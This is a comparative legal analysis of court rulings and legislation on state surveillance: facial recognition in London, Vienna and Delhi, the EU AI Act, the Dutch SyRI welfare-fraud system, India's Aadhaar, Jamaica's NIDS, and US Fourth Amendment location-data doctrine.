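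They continued their challenge against the new policy and lost on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), its summary of the ruling, lists three situations in which the policy allows live facial recognition:

- at places with a high level of crime or where missing people are likely to be;
- to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
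- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be present.

The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each use and assess whether it is proportionate, including any deterrent effect on protest. The judges found that these rules left no room for arbitrary decisions.

The claimants argued that the police could call almost any busy part of London a crime hotspot, and offered a mathematician's analysis to show it. The judges refused to admit the analysis because the legal test concerns how clearly a policy controls police discretion, not how much of the city it covers. That reading of the test is defensible, but it shows how little the test protects, since a policy could clearly allow cameras in most of London and still pass. Such a policy would have to be challenged as disproportionate, and the claimants had not made that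 argument.

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including about discrimination. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges, and the judges wrote that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination (quoted in Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*).

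The judges also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. A single scan may be no more intrusive than it was then, but police now scan many more faces. Big Brother Watch says police scanned 4.2 million faces in London in one year, more than eight times the South Wales total over two years. Thompson wants to appeal.

### Vienna: one photograph and 600,000 faces

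British judges accepted a policy that the police had written for themselves, but Austria's data protection authority demanded rules in a statute. In March 2023, police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped. He learned of the search only when he asked to see his data, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, an account by epicenter.works, the group that lodged his complaint.

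The police relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, a general power to compare identification data that parliament originally wrote for fingerprint records. In its 2026 decision, the authority found this power insufficient for two reasons. EU law on police data requires a national law that defines the purpose of such processing and the data involved. The law itself must also contain safeguards, so internal police instructions do not count.

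epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful. That follows from the authority's reasoning, though the decision concerned a single complaint. The Interior Ministry plans to appeal, according to Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* (2026).

The decision does not settle whether police should search for protesters' faces at all. Glukhin's case does not fully settle this for Austria either, because the Vienna police had accused the man of resisting state authority, which is more serious than failing to give notice of a protest. Even if parliament passed a detailed law, an Austrian court would still have to decide whether such a search was necessary.

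### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned police from using live "remote biometric identification" in public places, with exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

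A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions. Police may use the exceptions only to look for specific people, so scanning a crime hotspot for everyone on a general watchlist, as police do in London, would probably break these rules.

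The Act is more lenient on retrospective searches. Police must request approval within 48 hours, unless they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. The search in Vienna might well fall under that exemption. It would still need a proper basis in national law, because the Act does not replace the rules on police data.

Under the EU's AI Act, retrospective systems, and live ones that fall under an exception, count as high-risk. Suppliers must check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a state may exempt its police if it considers this requirement disproportionate. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them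 for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that high-risk police systems are also exempt from many transparency requirements.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore scan faces in a railway station without meeting any of the Act's conditions. People would have to rely on national law and the European Convention, as they do when a service taps a cable itself.

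### What a statute adds and takes away

Britain, which is outside the EU, plans its own law. The Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 that it would require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to similar technologies and other public bodies. The rules would apply to every force from the start, whereas Bridges waited more than two and a half years after the first scan for a ruling against one force.

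By 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. A parliamentary inquiry into police technology opened on 25 November, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

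How the law defines necessity matters most. The Home Office says police should use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. The law would end most hotspot deployments if officers needed specific intelligence about a person, but it would change little if a high crime rate were enough, because wanted people could be present in almost any busy street. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans.

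Its evidence for the technology is mixed. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but without figures for similar areas nobody can tell how much of this was due to the cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

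A statute can also make the power harder to challenge. British judges can quash a police policy that violates Convention rights, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, which leaves it in force. Clear legislation would also remove the argument that won in Cardiff and Vienna, that the rules were missing or too vague. The German bills on matching faces online would give police an express power too. Opponents would then have to argue mainly that the power is disproportionate, an argument Bridges lost.

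Parliaments could also allow more than the regulators advised. The EU's data protection board wrote, in guidelines that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in Glukhin's case, that remote biometric identification in public "does not have a place in a democratic society". A year later the EU legislature permitted it for a list of purposes. But even a precise statute would not have won the case for Russia, because the court assumed that the search had a legitimate aim and still found it unnecessary.

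## The Netherlands 2020: scoring welfare recipients for fraud

Article 8 of the European Convention, the basis for the facial recognition rulings in Strasbourg and Cardiff, also binds the authorities that pay benefits. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague used it to set aside the rules for SyRI, a Dutch system that searched government records for possible benefit and tax fraud. The judges objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI picked people out. They accepted the system's aim and did not object to risk scoring as such.

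### How SyRI worked

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), Dutch authorities had been matching records for about a decade before a law on SyRI took effect in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they compared water consumption with the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Unusual water use can suggest that someone has an undeclared partner or lives elsewhere.

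Under the 2014 law, two or more public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a joint project. Eligible bodies included municipalities, the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate. They could pool 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, education, benefits and whether a person had health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

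A foundation that handles data for municipalities merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the data through a risk model that gave points for each sign of possible fraud. If someone's points reached a preset cut-off, the foundation restored the person's identity and sent the data to the ministry, where analysts from the labour inspectorate decided who deserved an investigation. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of these people to the bodies in the project, and police and prosecutors could ask for it too. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

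The government told the court that the model gave rarer signs more points. But a rare sign is evidence of fraud only if it is more common among fraudsters than among honest people. The legislative papers gave the example of a person who has several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time. Even if that is unusual, an investigator learns little from it without knowing how many such people turned out to be hiding income. The government said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that the signs had worked in practice, but it gave the judges no way to check this.

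The authorities launched five projects under the new rules, covering areas such as Bloemhof, Hillesluis and the Afrikaander neighbourhood in Rotterdam, and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

### Why the judges used a treaty

Article 120 of the Dutch constitution bars courts from reviewing whether an act of parliament is constitutional, so challengers could not use the constitution's privacy clause against the SyRI law. However, Articles 93 and 94 require judges to apply treaty provisions that bind everyone and to disregard any statute that conflicts with them. Dutch judges can therefore refuse to apply an act of parliament that violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which British judges cannot do.

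Four civil society groups won the case, with support from the trade union federation FNV. Two writers had also sued, but the judges dismissed their claims because they could not show that SyRI had used their data. Hardly anyone could have shown this, since the authorities did not have to tell people when their data was used. The case went ahead only because Dutch law also lets organisations sue on behalf of the public.

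### What was wrong with a hidden model

The judges agreed that the state had a strong reason to act. The state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and one billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute these figures.

On the other side of the balance, the judges cited *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 Strasbourg judgment on DNA profiles and fingerprints that British police had kept indefinitely. The Strasbourg court said that a state claiming to pioneer a new technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Netherlands made no such claim for SyRI, and its SyRI law limited how long data could be stored. The Hague judges applied the principle anyway, because the technology was developing quickly and people could hardly tell how such a system affected them. This extension matters because many more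 governments adopt new technology than claim to have pioneered it.

The judges thought the responsibility required the law to let people weigh the interests at stake in a transparent and verifiable way. A person who was the subject of a risk report could not easily contest it without knowing what had triggered it. Other people whose data was processed could not find out whether the authorities had been entitled to process it.

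The court could not check how SyRI worked either, because the government had not disclosed the model. The government described it as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, but the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had likened it to self-learning systems. The judges assumed in the government's favour that it was not yet using this kind of machine learning, but noted, as the German court did in 2023, that the law would have allowed it.

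The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. Investigators who look mainly in poor districts will find most of their cases there, which seems to confirm that they were right to look there. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The inspectorate's analysts were supposed to remove false matches, but the judges did not think this was enough, because nobody outside the inspectorate knew how the analysts decided.

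They also found a fault in the approval process. Each agency assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body considered what the combined files would reveal. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The judges struck down the rules without identifying anyone SyRI had wrongly accused. A critic could object to that, but only the state had the evidence, and the judges did not let it benefit from its silence. The Strasbourg judges took the same approach in Glukhin's case.

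### What the ruling left in place

The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the four groups and the people they represent. One of the groups, Privacy First, represents all Dutch citizens, so the ruling ended the system in practice. The government did not appeal.

The ruling against SyRI left agencies with their general power to exchange data to fight fraud, and the judges refused to order the state to destroy the data it had collected for SyRI. The victory was therefore narrower than Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, suggested. He had submitted a brief against SyRI and called the ruling a "clear victory", the American Society of International Law reported.

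### Would people game the model?

The government had kept the model secret because it feared that people who knew the signs of fraud would adjust their behaviour. The judges did not test or reject this argument. They treated the secrecy as the state's choice and made the state bear the consequences in court. They also declined to order the state to publish the models from two projects, since the claimants could request them in a separate administrative procedure.

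The judges wrote that the law failed without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate". The ruling therefore does not require governments to publish every model. A confidential examination of the model by an independent expert might have been such a safeguard.

How much people gain from knowing the signs depends on how easily they can change them. Someone who learns that low water use suggests an empty flat can leave a tap running. Tax records that come from an employer are much harder to alter. Sometimes the government wants the change in behaviour, for example if a welfare recipient declares her savings because she knows the agency will compare her claim with tax data.

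UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, has used a "risk scan" since 2022 to find applicants who lost their job through their own fault, for instance by resigning. It lists the scan in a public register of algorithms and explains on its website how the scan works. The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported in its May 2025 *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* that staff found such cases in 17 per cent of the files the scan selected, compared with 5.5 per cent of files chosen at random. The staff did not know which files the scan had selected, so its selection could not influence their findings.

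The scan is thus about three times as good as random checks at finding cases, even though UWV describes it publicly. It relies on facts such as employment history and earlier claims, which applicants can hardly change. The figures do not show what would happen if UWV published the exact weight of each factor. But even if publishing the weights cut the success rate by a third, to about 11 per cent, the scan would still find twice as many cases as random checks.

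### Secrecy in welfare and security cases

Secrecy is easier to justify in terrorism investigations than in checks on welfare recipients. A suspect who learns that the police are watching him may destroy evidence or attack sooner, and nobody can undo a killing. A benefits agency that misses a false claim may still discover it later and demand the money back. Claimants also know that the agency may check them, so telling them that it has compared their records reveals less. A claimant who loses her benefit also needs to know the reasons to appeal.

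The claimants cited judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on secret surveillance. The Hague District Court declined to follow them point by point because SyRI had nothing to do with national security. By the same logic, the government could hardly claim the secrecy that courts accept in intelligence work.

Even in security cases, though, courts rarely let a state hide its methods from judges. Under the EU ruling on air passengers, for instance, a court must be able to examine the screening criteria. The Dutch government gave the judges no information about SyRI that they could verify, which probably would not have been enough for a counter-terrorism system either. An agency may have good reasons to keep its criteria from a suspect, but those reasons seldom apply to a judge who can keep the criteria confidential.

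### Did SyRI find fraud?

The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results. The judges cited the government's estimates of total fraud but no figures on how much of it SyRI had uncovered. They held that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to prove in advance that a measure works, and they did not consider SyRI unsuitable.

This was lenient, because the size of a problem doesn't show whether a particular tool helps to solve it. The authorities had used SyRI or its predecessors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and the later rules required participants to report the outcome of each risk report, so the government should have had results to show. It also needed a comparison with people chosen at random, as UWV now makes for its scan.

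Both sides can use that comparison. UWV estimates that the scan costs about 14 million euros and could save between 29 and 44 million a year. The comparison also shows that 83 per cent of the people the scan selects have done nothing wrong, so an agency that treated selection as proof would usually be mistaken.

### The data-sharing law

The lower house of parliament passed a broader law on data sharing on 17 December 2020, less than eleven months after the ruling. The upper house did not approve it until June 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) gives 1 March 2025 as the law's starting date. The law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, financial crime, hidden assets, and complex personal problems such as domestic violence. None of them exists mainly to find benefit fraud, so the law does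 not simply bring SyRI back.

Several provisions of the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) respond to the faults that the judges found in SyRI. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain to the public which patterns and indicators it uses, or the logic behind them. A person must check that each result was produced carefully before anyone passes it on. The law also bans algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check. *Amendement van het lid Buitenweg* (Buitenweg, 2020) proposed that ban, citing SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

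According to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2024), only one of the four partnerships, iCOV, may carry out automated analysis. iCOV looks for hidden criminal wealth, and the people hiding it have more money and more reason to evade detection than most people on benefits. If iCOV can explain its indicators to the public, it is hard to see why SyRI's had to stay entirely secret.

Other parts of the law are weaker. A committee must assess whether new kinds of processing are lawful, but the participants appoint it, so it may not provide the independent check that the judges found lacking in 2020. Partnerships may normally keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two under SyRI. They must publish yearly feedback on how effective their results are, but can withhold it if publication would seriously endanger their work, which gives a legal basis to the old argument that disclosure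 would help people evade detection.

In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra cited the data protection authority's warning that the law could allow large-scale surveillance of citizens. The trade magazine Computable reported that FNV and a council that represents benefit recipients feared new benefits scandals.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The ban on untraceable algorithms applies only to the partnerships, so it does not cover a model that a single agency runs, such as UWV's scan. The Algemene Rekenkamer examined the scan for 55 risks and found that UWV controlled most of them well. But UWV did not actively tell applicants that it was processing their data, which breaks EU data protection rules. Its controls on changes to the software were also weak, so someone could alter the model unnoticed. An explanation on a website would then be of little use, because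 UWV could not be sure that it still described the model in use.

UWV tested the scan for indirect discrimination by age and sex, but not yet by race or nationality. Reading the model's rules would not reveal whether it discriminates in these ways, because a rule that looks neutral, such as one about gaps in employment, may affect recent immigrants more than others. Finding out requires comparing results between groups, and UWV has begun a pilot with the national statistics office to work out how to do this.

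The Court of Audit can criticise an algorithm but cannot order an agency to stop using it. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) called for improvements to the algorithm that Customs uses for export checks. A year earlier, the court had found serious defects in an algorithm that the benefits service uses to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the service had found most of them through the algorithm. But staff who look for abuse could read the notes that parents' advisers made, so parents who asked for help might have supplied evidence against themselves.

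The service still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*.

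## India and Jamaica: national biometric identity systems

In 2018, judges in India ruled by four votes to one that Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, could continue. It held the fingerprints of more than a billion people, many of whom needed it to collect subsidised food, whereas the fraud-detection system that the Dutch judges stopped had run in a few poor districts. Less than seven months after the Indian ruling, three judges in Jamaica considered much the same questions about a planned biometric scheme and struck it down.

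### Nine judges find a right to privacy

Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number and links it to ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. The government began enrolling people in 2010, but parliament did not pass a law for the system until 2016. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, challenged Aadhaar in the Supreme Court in 2012. The government answered that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy, citing an eight-judge ruling of 1954 and a six-judge ruling of 1962. In India, only a larger bench can overrule a precedent, so the court assembled nine judges to decide whether the right existed before it ruled on Aadhaar.

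On 24 August 2017 all nine judges agreed that India's constitution protects privacy. A law journal note on the case, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Ret'd) and Anr v. Union of India and Ors*, calls their unanimity rare. Article 21 of the constitution forbids the state to take away anyone's life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law. It does not mention privacy, but the order that all nine signed, as quoted by the American digital rights group EFF, makes privacy "an intrinsic part" of that guarantee and of the constitution's other basic freedoms.

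Justice D.Y. Chandrachud wrote the leading opinion for himself and three colleagues. He reasoned that people cannot live with dignity or make their own choices if the state can watch everything they do, so liberty already includes privacy. He extended the right to privacy to cover control over personal information, an idea close to German informational self-determination. He also approved nine data protection principles from a 2012 expert report. According to the media law blog Inforrm (2017), these have much in common with European principles.

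His conclusions, which the news site The Wire reproduces, set three conditions for an intrusion. A law must authorise it, the state must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must be proportionate, meaning there is a "rational nexus" between the aim and the means. Read literally, the last condition is weaker than the German test, since fingerprinting every resident is rationally connected to catching burglars. By 2018 the Indian judges were also considering necessity and the final weighing, so the Aadhaar case depended on how strictly they held the government to both.

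### Why four judges upheld Aadhaar

About 1.2 billion people had enrolled by the time of the judgment on 26 September 2018. At a ration shop, a customer gives her identity number and puts a finger on a reader. The central database checks whether the print matches the one stored under that number. The government wanted this check because people were collecting food in the names of dead or invented customers. The check can't stop a shopkeeper from giving a real customer less rice than he records.

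Justice A.K. Sikri, writing for three of the four judges in the majority, accepted the aim and considered the intrusion small. The central database does not record what a person is buying or why, so he thought the state could not easily use it to build profiles. On necessity, he relied on the challengers' failure to suggest a less intrusive method that would work equally well. In the final weighing, he counted dignity on both sides. People lose some privacy when they give their fingerprints, but a poor family gains dignity when it receives its food, and he gave that gain more weight. The state's duty to the poor largely decided the case, whereas German judges had refused in 2006 to let the state's duty to protect life override the usual limits.

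The Legal Quorum's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* describes the majority as upholding Aadhaar with significant caveats. The main ones were these:

- Private companies could no longer demand Aadhaar from customers under a contract, and banks and phone companies could no longer make people link their accounts and numbers to it.
- The authority that runs the system could keep records of identity checks for six months instead of five years.
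- A senior official could no longer order disclosure on grounds of national security without a judge's involvement.
- Schools could not require Aadhaar for admission, and children could leave the system when they came of age.

The rule on phone numbers failed the first condition of the 2017 test because the government had imposed it by circular, without a statute to authorise it. People still needed Aadhaar to receive many benefits and to file tax returns. Parliament loosened the limit on companies in 2019, when it amended the law to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. In January 2025 the government opened Aadhaar to more private services that obtain official approval.

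### People whom the system turned away

The court heard several figures on failed checks. The state said the system was 99.76 per cent accurate, but an error rate of 0.24 per cent would affect almost three million of 1.2 billion people. The authority reported that 88 per cent of checks for government services succeeded, so about one in eight failed. The government's own Economic Survey for 2016–17 had cited failure rates of 49 per cent in the state of Jharkhand and 37 per cent in Rajasthan.

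A customer whose fingerprint check fails may still get food by trying another finger or, under official instructions, showing a different document. But manual labourers and old people often have worn fingerprints, so the failures are likely to affect many of those who most need the food. The majority dismissed the problem as an "unproven plea of exclusion of some" and told the government to correct the faults.

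*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) provided better evidence after the ruling, by studying a randomised introduction of fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and the roughly one-fifth of customers who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. Theft fell sharply once officials used sales records from the fingerprint system to decide how much grain each shop should get, but customers then received less as well. The system could therefore save money, as the government claimed, but it also excluded some genuine customers, and part of the saving came from reducing what genuine customers received.

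### Justice Chandrachud's dissent

Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act, partly for a reason specific to India. The government had passed the Act as a money bill, a type of law meant for taxes and spending that the upper house cannot block, and he called this a fraud on the constitution.

His other reasons could apply in any country. He thought the state had to prove that milder methods would not work, and that it had failed to do so. He took the failure rates in the Economic Survey seriously and wrote that constitutional guarantees could not be subject to "the vicissitudes of technology". He also warned about many agencies recording the same number. A woman's tax file, medical records and phone account may sit in separate databases, but anyone with access to all of them can link them through her Aadhaar number. The German judges gave a similar warning about a uniform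 personal identifier in 1983.

The majority was probably right that the central database reveals little by itself. That doesn't answer Justice Chandrachud's dissent, because officials could assemble the profile from the other databases. Still, he would have let the government keep the data for a year, without using them, while parliament considered a new law.

### A scheme nobody had joined

Jamaica's parliament passed its National Identification and Registration Act on 21 November 2017, with 268 amendments and the opposition absent, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019). The law required all citizens, and anyone who had lived in Jamaica legally for at least six months, to enrol. They would have needed an identity card to use government services, and the authorities had not decided which biometrics to collect (Biometric Update's *Jamaica's Constitutional Court strikes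 down national biometric system*).

Julian Robinson, general secretary of the opposition People's National Party, supported a national identity system in principle but challenged parts of the Act. The attorney general called some of his claims "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right". Chief Justice Bryan Sykes replied in the Supreme Court's judgment, *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), that the law has no test for identifying "naked politics".

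She also argued that the case was premature, because the Act was not in force and the government was still preparing a data protection law and detailed rules. But Jamaica's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms lets people sue if the state "is likely to" violate their rights, so Robinson could sue before the system held his fingerprints.

On 12 April 2019 all three judges found that the scheme violated the Charter. Sykes explained that the rest of the Act could not stand without the offending provisions (Jamaicans for Justice, *NIDS struck down!*, 2019). The judges had studied the Aadhaar ruling closely. Sykes wrote that he generally preferred Justice Chandrachud's approach, in which he found "a greater sensitivity to the issues of privacy and freedom".

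### What separated the two results

| | India, 2018 | Jamaica, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Enrolment voluntary in name, but necessary for many benefits and for tax returns | A criminal offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse |
| Burden of proof | The challengers could not name a milder method that would work as well | The state had to justify the restriction |
| System in use | About 1.2 billion people enrolled | Act not yet in force |

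The two systems clearly differ in whether the law compels people to enroll, but the difference is smaller in practice. A family that cannot afford food without a subsidy is hardly free to refuse Aadhaar, and losing its rations may be harder to bear than a fine.

The burden of proof probably explains more of the difference between the results. Jamaica's Charter, adopted in 2011, permits only restrictions that are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", and the judges drew on Canadian case law to apply it. Sykes held that the presumption in favour of a statute no longer worked as it had before the Charter. If nobody knows whether a plain photo card would prevent as much fraud as a fingerprint check, the government wins under Justice Sikri's approach because the challengers haven't shown that it would, but loses in Jamaica because the government hasn't shown that it wouldn't.

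The majority of the Indian judges stressed that Aadhaar served hundreds of millions of people, though nobody can say how much its size influenced them. The court also made the decision harder by taking six years to reach it. It ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar number, but enrolment continued. Jamaica's judges faced no such pressure, since striking down the Act cut nobody off from a service they were using.

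The Jamaican ruling did not forbid national identity systems, and Sykes said expressly that the case was not about whether to allow them. In 2021 parliament passed a new law that makes enrolment voluntary.

### Spyware and the data protection law

India's right to privacy has since led to many court hearings on surveillance but few firm limits. In 2021 reporters found the phone numbers of Indian journalists and politicians on a list of possible targets of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO sells to governments. The government would not tell the Supreme Court whether it had used Pegasus. The court said that the state does not get "a free pass" whenever it mentions national security, and appointed a technical committee under a retired judge.

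In August 2022 the court disclosed that the committee had found malware on five of 29 phones but could not establish that it was Pegasus, and that the government had not cooperated. In April 2025 the judges said that a state may possess spyware, that the question was whom it used the spyware against, and that they would not release any report touching on national security. The judges in The Hague and Strasbourg had held a government's silence against it, but the Indian government has so far faced few consequences for its silence in the Pegasus case.

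Parliament passed a general data protection law in 2023, but Section 17 lets the government exempt any state agency for reasons such as security or public order. Most of the law's duties also do not apply when the police prevent or investigate offences. The law therefore regulates a shop's customer list more strictly than a police database of faces. On 12 March 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a challenge to the law, and the chief justice wondered how to protect individuals if it contained "sweeping provisions" (Bawa, *Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?*, 2026). A separate challenge contests the law's changes to the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law (Counterview, *Supreme Court issues notice on plea challenging RTI amendment via DPDP Act*, 2026).

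Indian courts have also received challenges to police use of biometrics. The activist S.Q. Masood brought the country's first case on facial recognition after police in Hyderabad stopped him, told him to remove his face mask during the pandemic and photographed him against his will (The Star's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022)). The High Court of Telangana ordered the state to reply in January 2022. In February 2026 the Delhi High Court also ordered a reply, in two students' challenge to a 2022 law on police biometrics, according to the OECD's *Delhi High Court Reviews Legal Challenge to AI-Enabled Biometric Data Collection* (2026). In March 2026, however, the Supreme Court declined to take a case from a professor who objected to wildlife cameras filming tribal communities, and referred the professor to the authorities (Shrivastava (2026), in *Wildlife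 Surveillance & Tribal Privacy*).

### Cameras at Jantar Mantar

The clearest test of the right may come from a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a designated protest site in New Delhi. Students and other young people gathered there in June and July 2026 to protest over leaked examination papers. A.A. Rahim, an opposition member of the upper house, alleges in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026) that the police filmed the crowd from drones, vans and their own phones. He says they ran the faces through recognition software in a vehicle and in officers' smart glasses, and took fingerprints at random.

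The petition cites a police reply to an information request in 2022, which said that police treat a similarity score of 80 per cent as a positive match. A score of 80 per cent does not mean the match has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Reliable facts about the system are hard to get, and India's information commission has criticised Delhi's police for "patently incorrect" replies about it (ThePrint's *CIC directs Delhi Police to disclose accurate information on facial-recognition technology*).

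Rahim mainly argues that no statute lets the police collect biometric data from people at a lawful assembly. He says the 2022 law covers only people who have been arrested or convicted, and a few similar groups. The first condition of the 2017 test is that a statute must authorise the collection, and the data protection authority in Vienna decided against the police on much the same ground. The Delhi police say that they lawfully hold the biometrics of people with criminal records. That may justify the database, but the police would still need a law that lets them scan the crowd.

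Solicitor General Tushar Mehta gave a broader defence on 24 July, in a related case before the Delhi High Court. He said that the police film every protest, that protesters post videos of themselves, and that a claim to privacy in a public place is "ironical" (*Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026)). Justice Chandrachud had already rejected the last point in 2017, writing that people do not lose their privacy merely by being in public. Posting a video of a protest is also different from comparing protesters' faces with a criminal database.

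On 28 July the Supreme Court of India ordered the police to preserve their footage and not to publish protesters' data. It also barred coercive measures against the students, except those with "criminal antecedents" (*Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (2026)). The order did not mention facial recognition, but the software's results mattered because they could show which students fell under the exception. In August the police told the court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records in one week, and that they had not used it for indiscriminate surveillance (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests only to find those with criminal record*). The police may not have kept profiles of everyone else, but the system had to scan the whole crowd to find people with records.

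Some of the matches were apparently wrong. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for examination candidates, reports that a check of 205 people on the list found at least 25 who were in Delhi prisons on the dates when the system placed them at the protest. If those 205 were typical, about 350 of the 2,873 matches were false. The true number could be higher, because this method reveals only errors about people who were in prison. The summary also reports that the court quashed the criminal cases against protesters but let the government proceed against the people the software had identified.

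Chaturvedi (2026), in *India dispatch*, accuses the Supreme Court of improvising its rules on protests from one hearing to the next. On 3 November the court asked the government to respond to a plea against facial surveillance at protest sites, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in public (Jain, 2026, *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*). If the judges require a statute, parliament can pass one. The judges would then have to decide, as in the Aadhaar case, whether the police must prove that ordinary cameras are inadequate or the protesters must prove that they are adequate.

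## United States: location data and the Fourth Amendment

The phrase behind Justice Bagchi's question, a "reasonable expectation of privacy", comes from American law. US judges derive limits on surveillance from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The US constitution has no general right of dignity or personality that they could use instead. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history from Google.

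The Fourth Amendment restricts only searches and seizures, so much depends on what counts as a "search". Police who search for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant from a magistrate. The magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence, and the warrant must describe the search precisely. If an act is neither a search nor a seizure, the Amendment doesn't require police to have a judge's approval or a reason. American judges usually have to choose between requiring a warrant and imposing no conditions, whereas German judges can attach mild conditions to a mild interference.

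### When watching becomes a search

To decide whether a search had occurred, judges until the 1960s mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though no agent had entered the booth. Under the test that developed from this case, the state conducts a search if it intrudes on something that a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

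Justice Neil Gorsuch objects that nobody knows whether the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect. If it concerns what they actually expect, people who live among cameras could lose protection if they stop expecting privacy. The Supreme Court has partly avoided this problem by trying to preserve as much privacy from the government as people had in 1791.

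The test has a large exception, the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose protection for information they give to a company or another person. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979, reasoning that customers take the risk that a company will pass on what they tell it. The bank records were documents such as cheques and deposit slips, whereas a smartphone user now gives several companies a record of most of her day.

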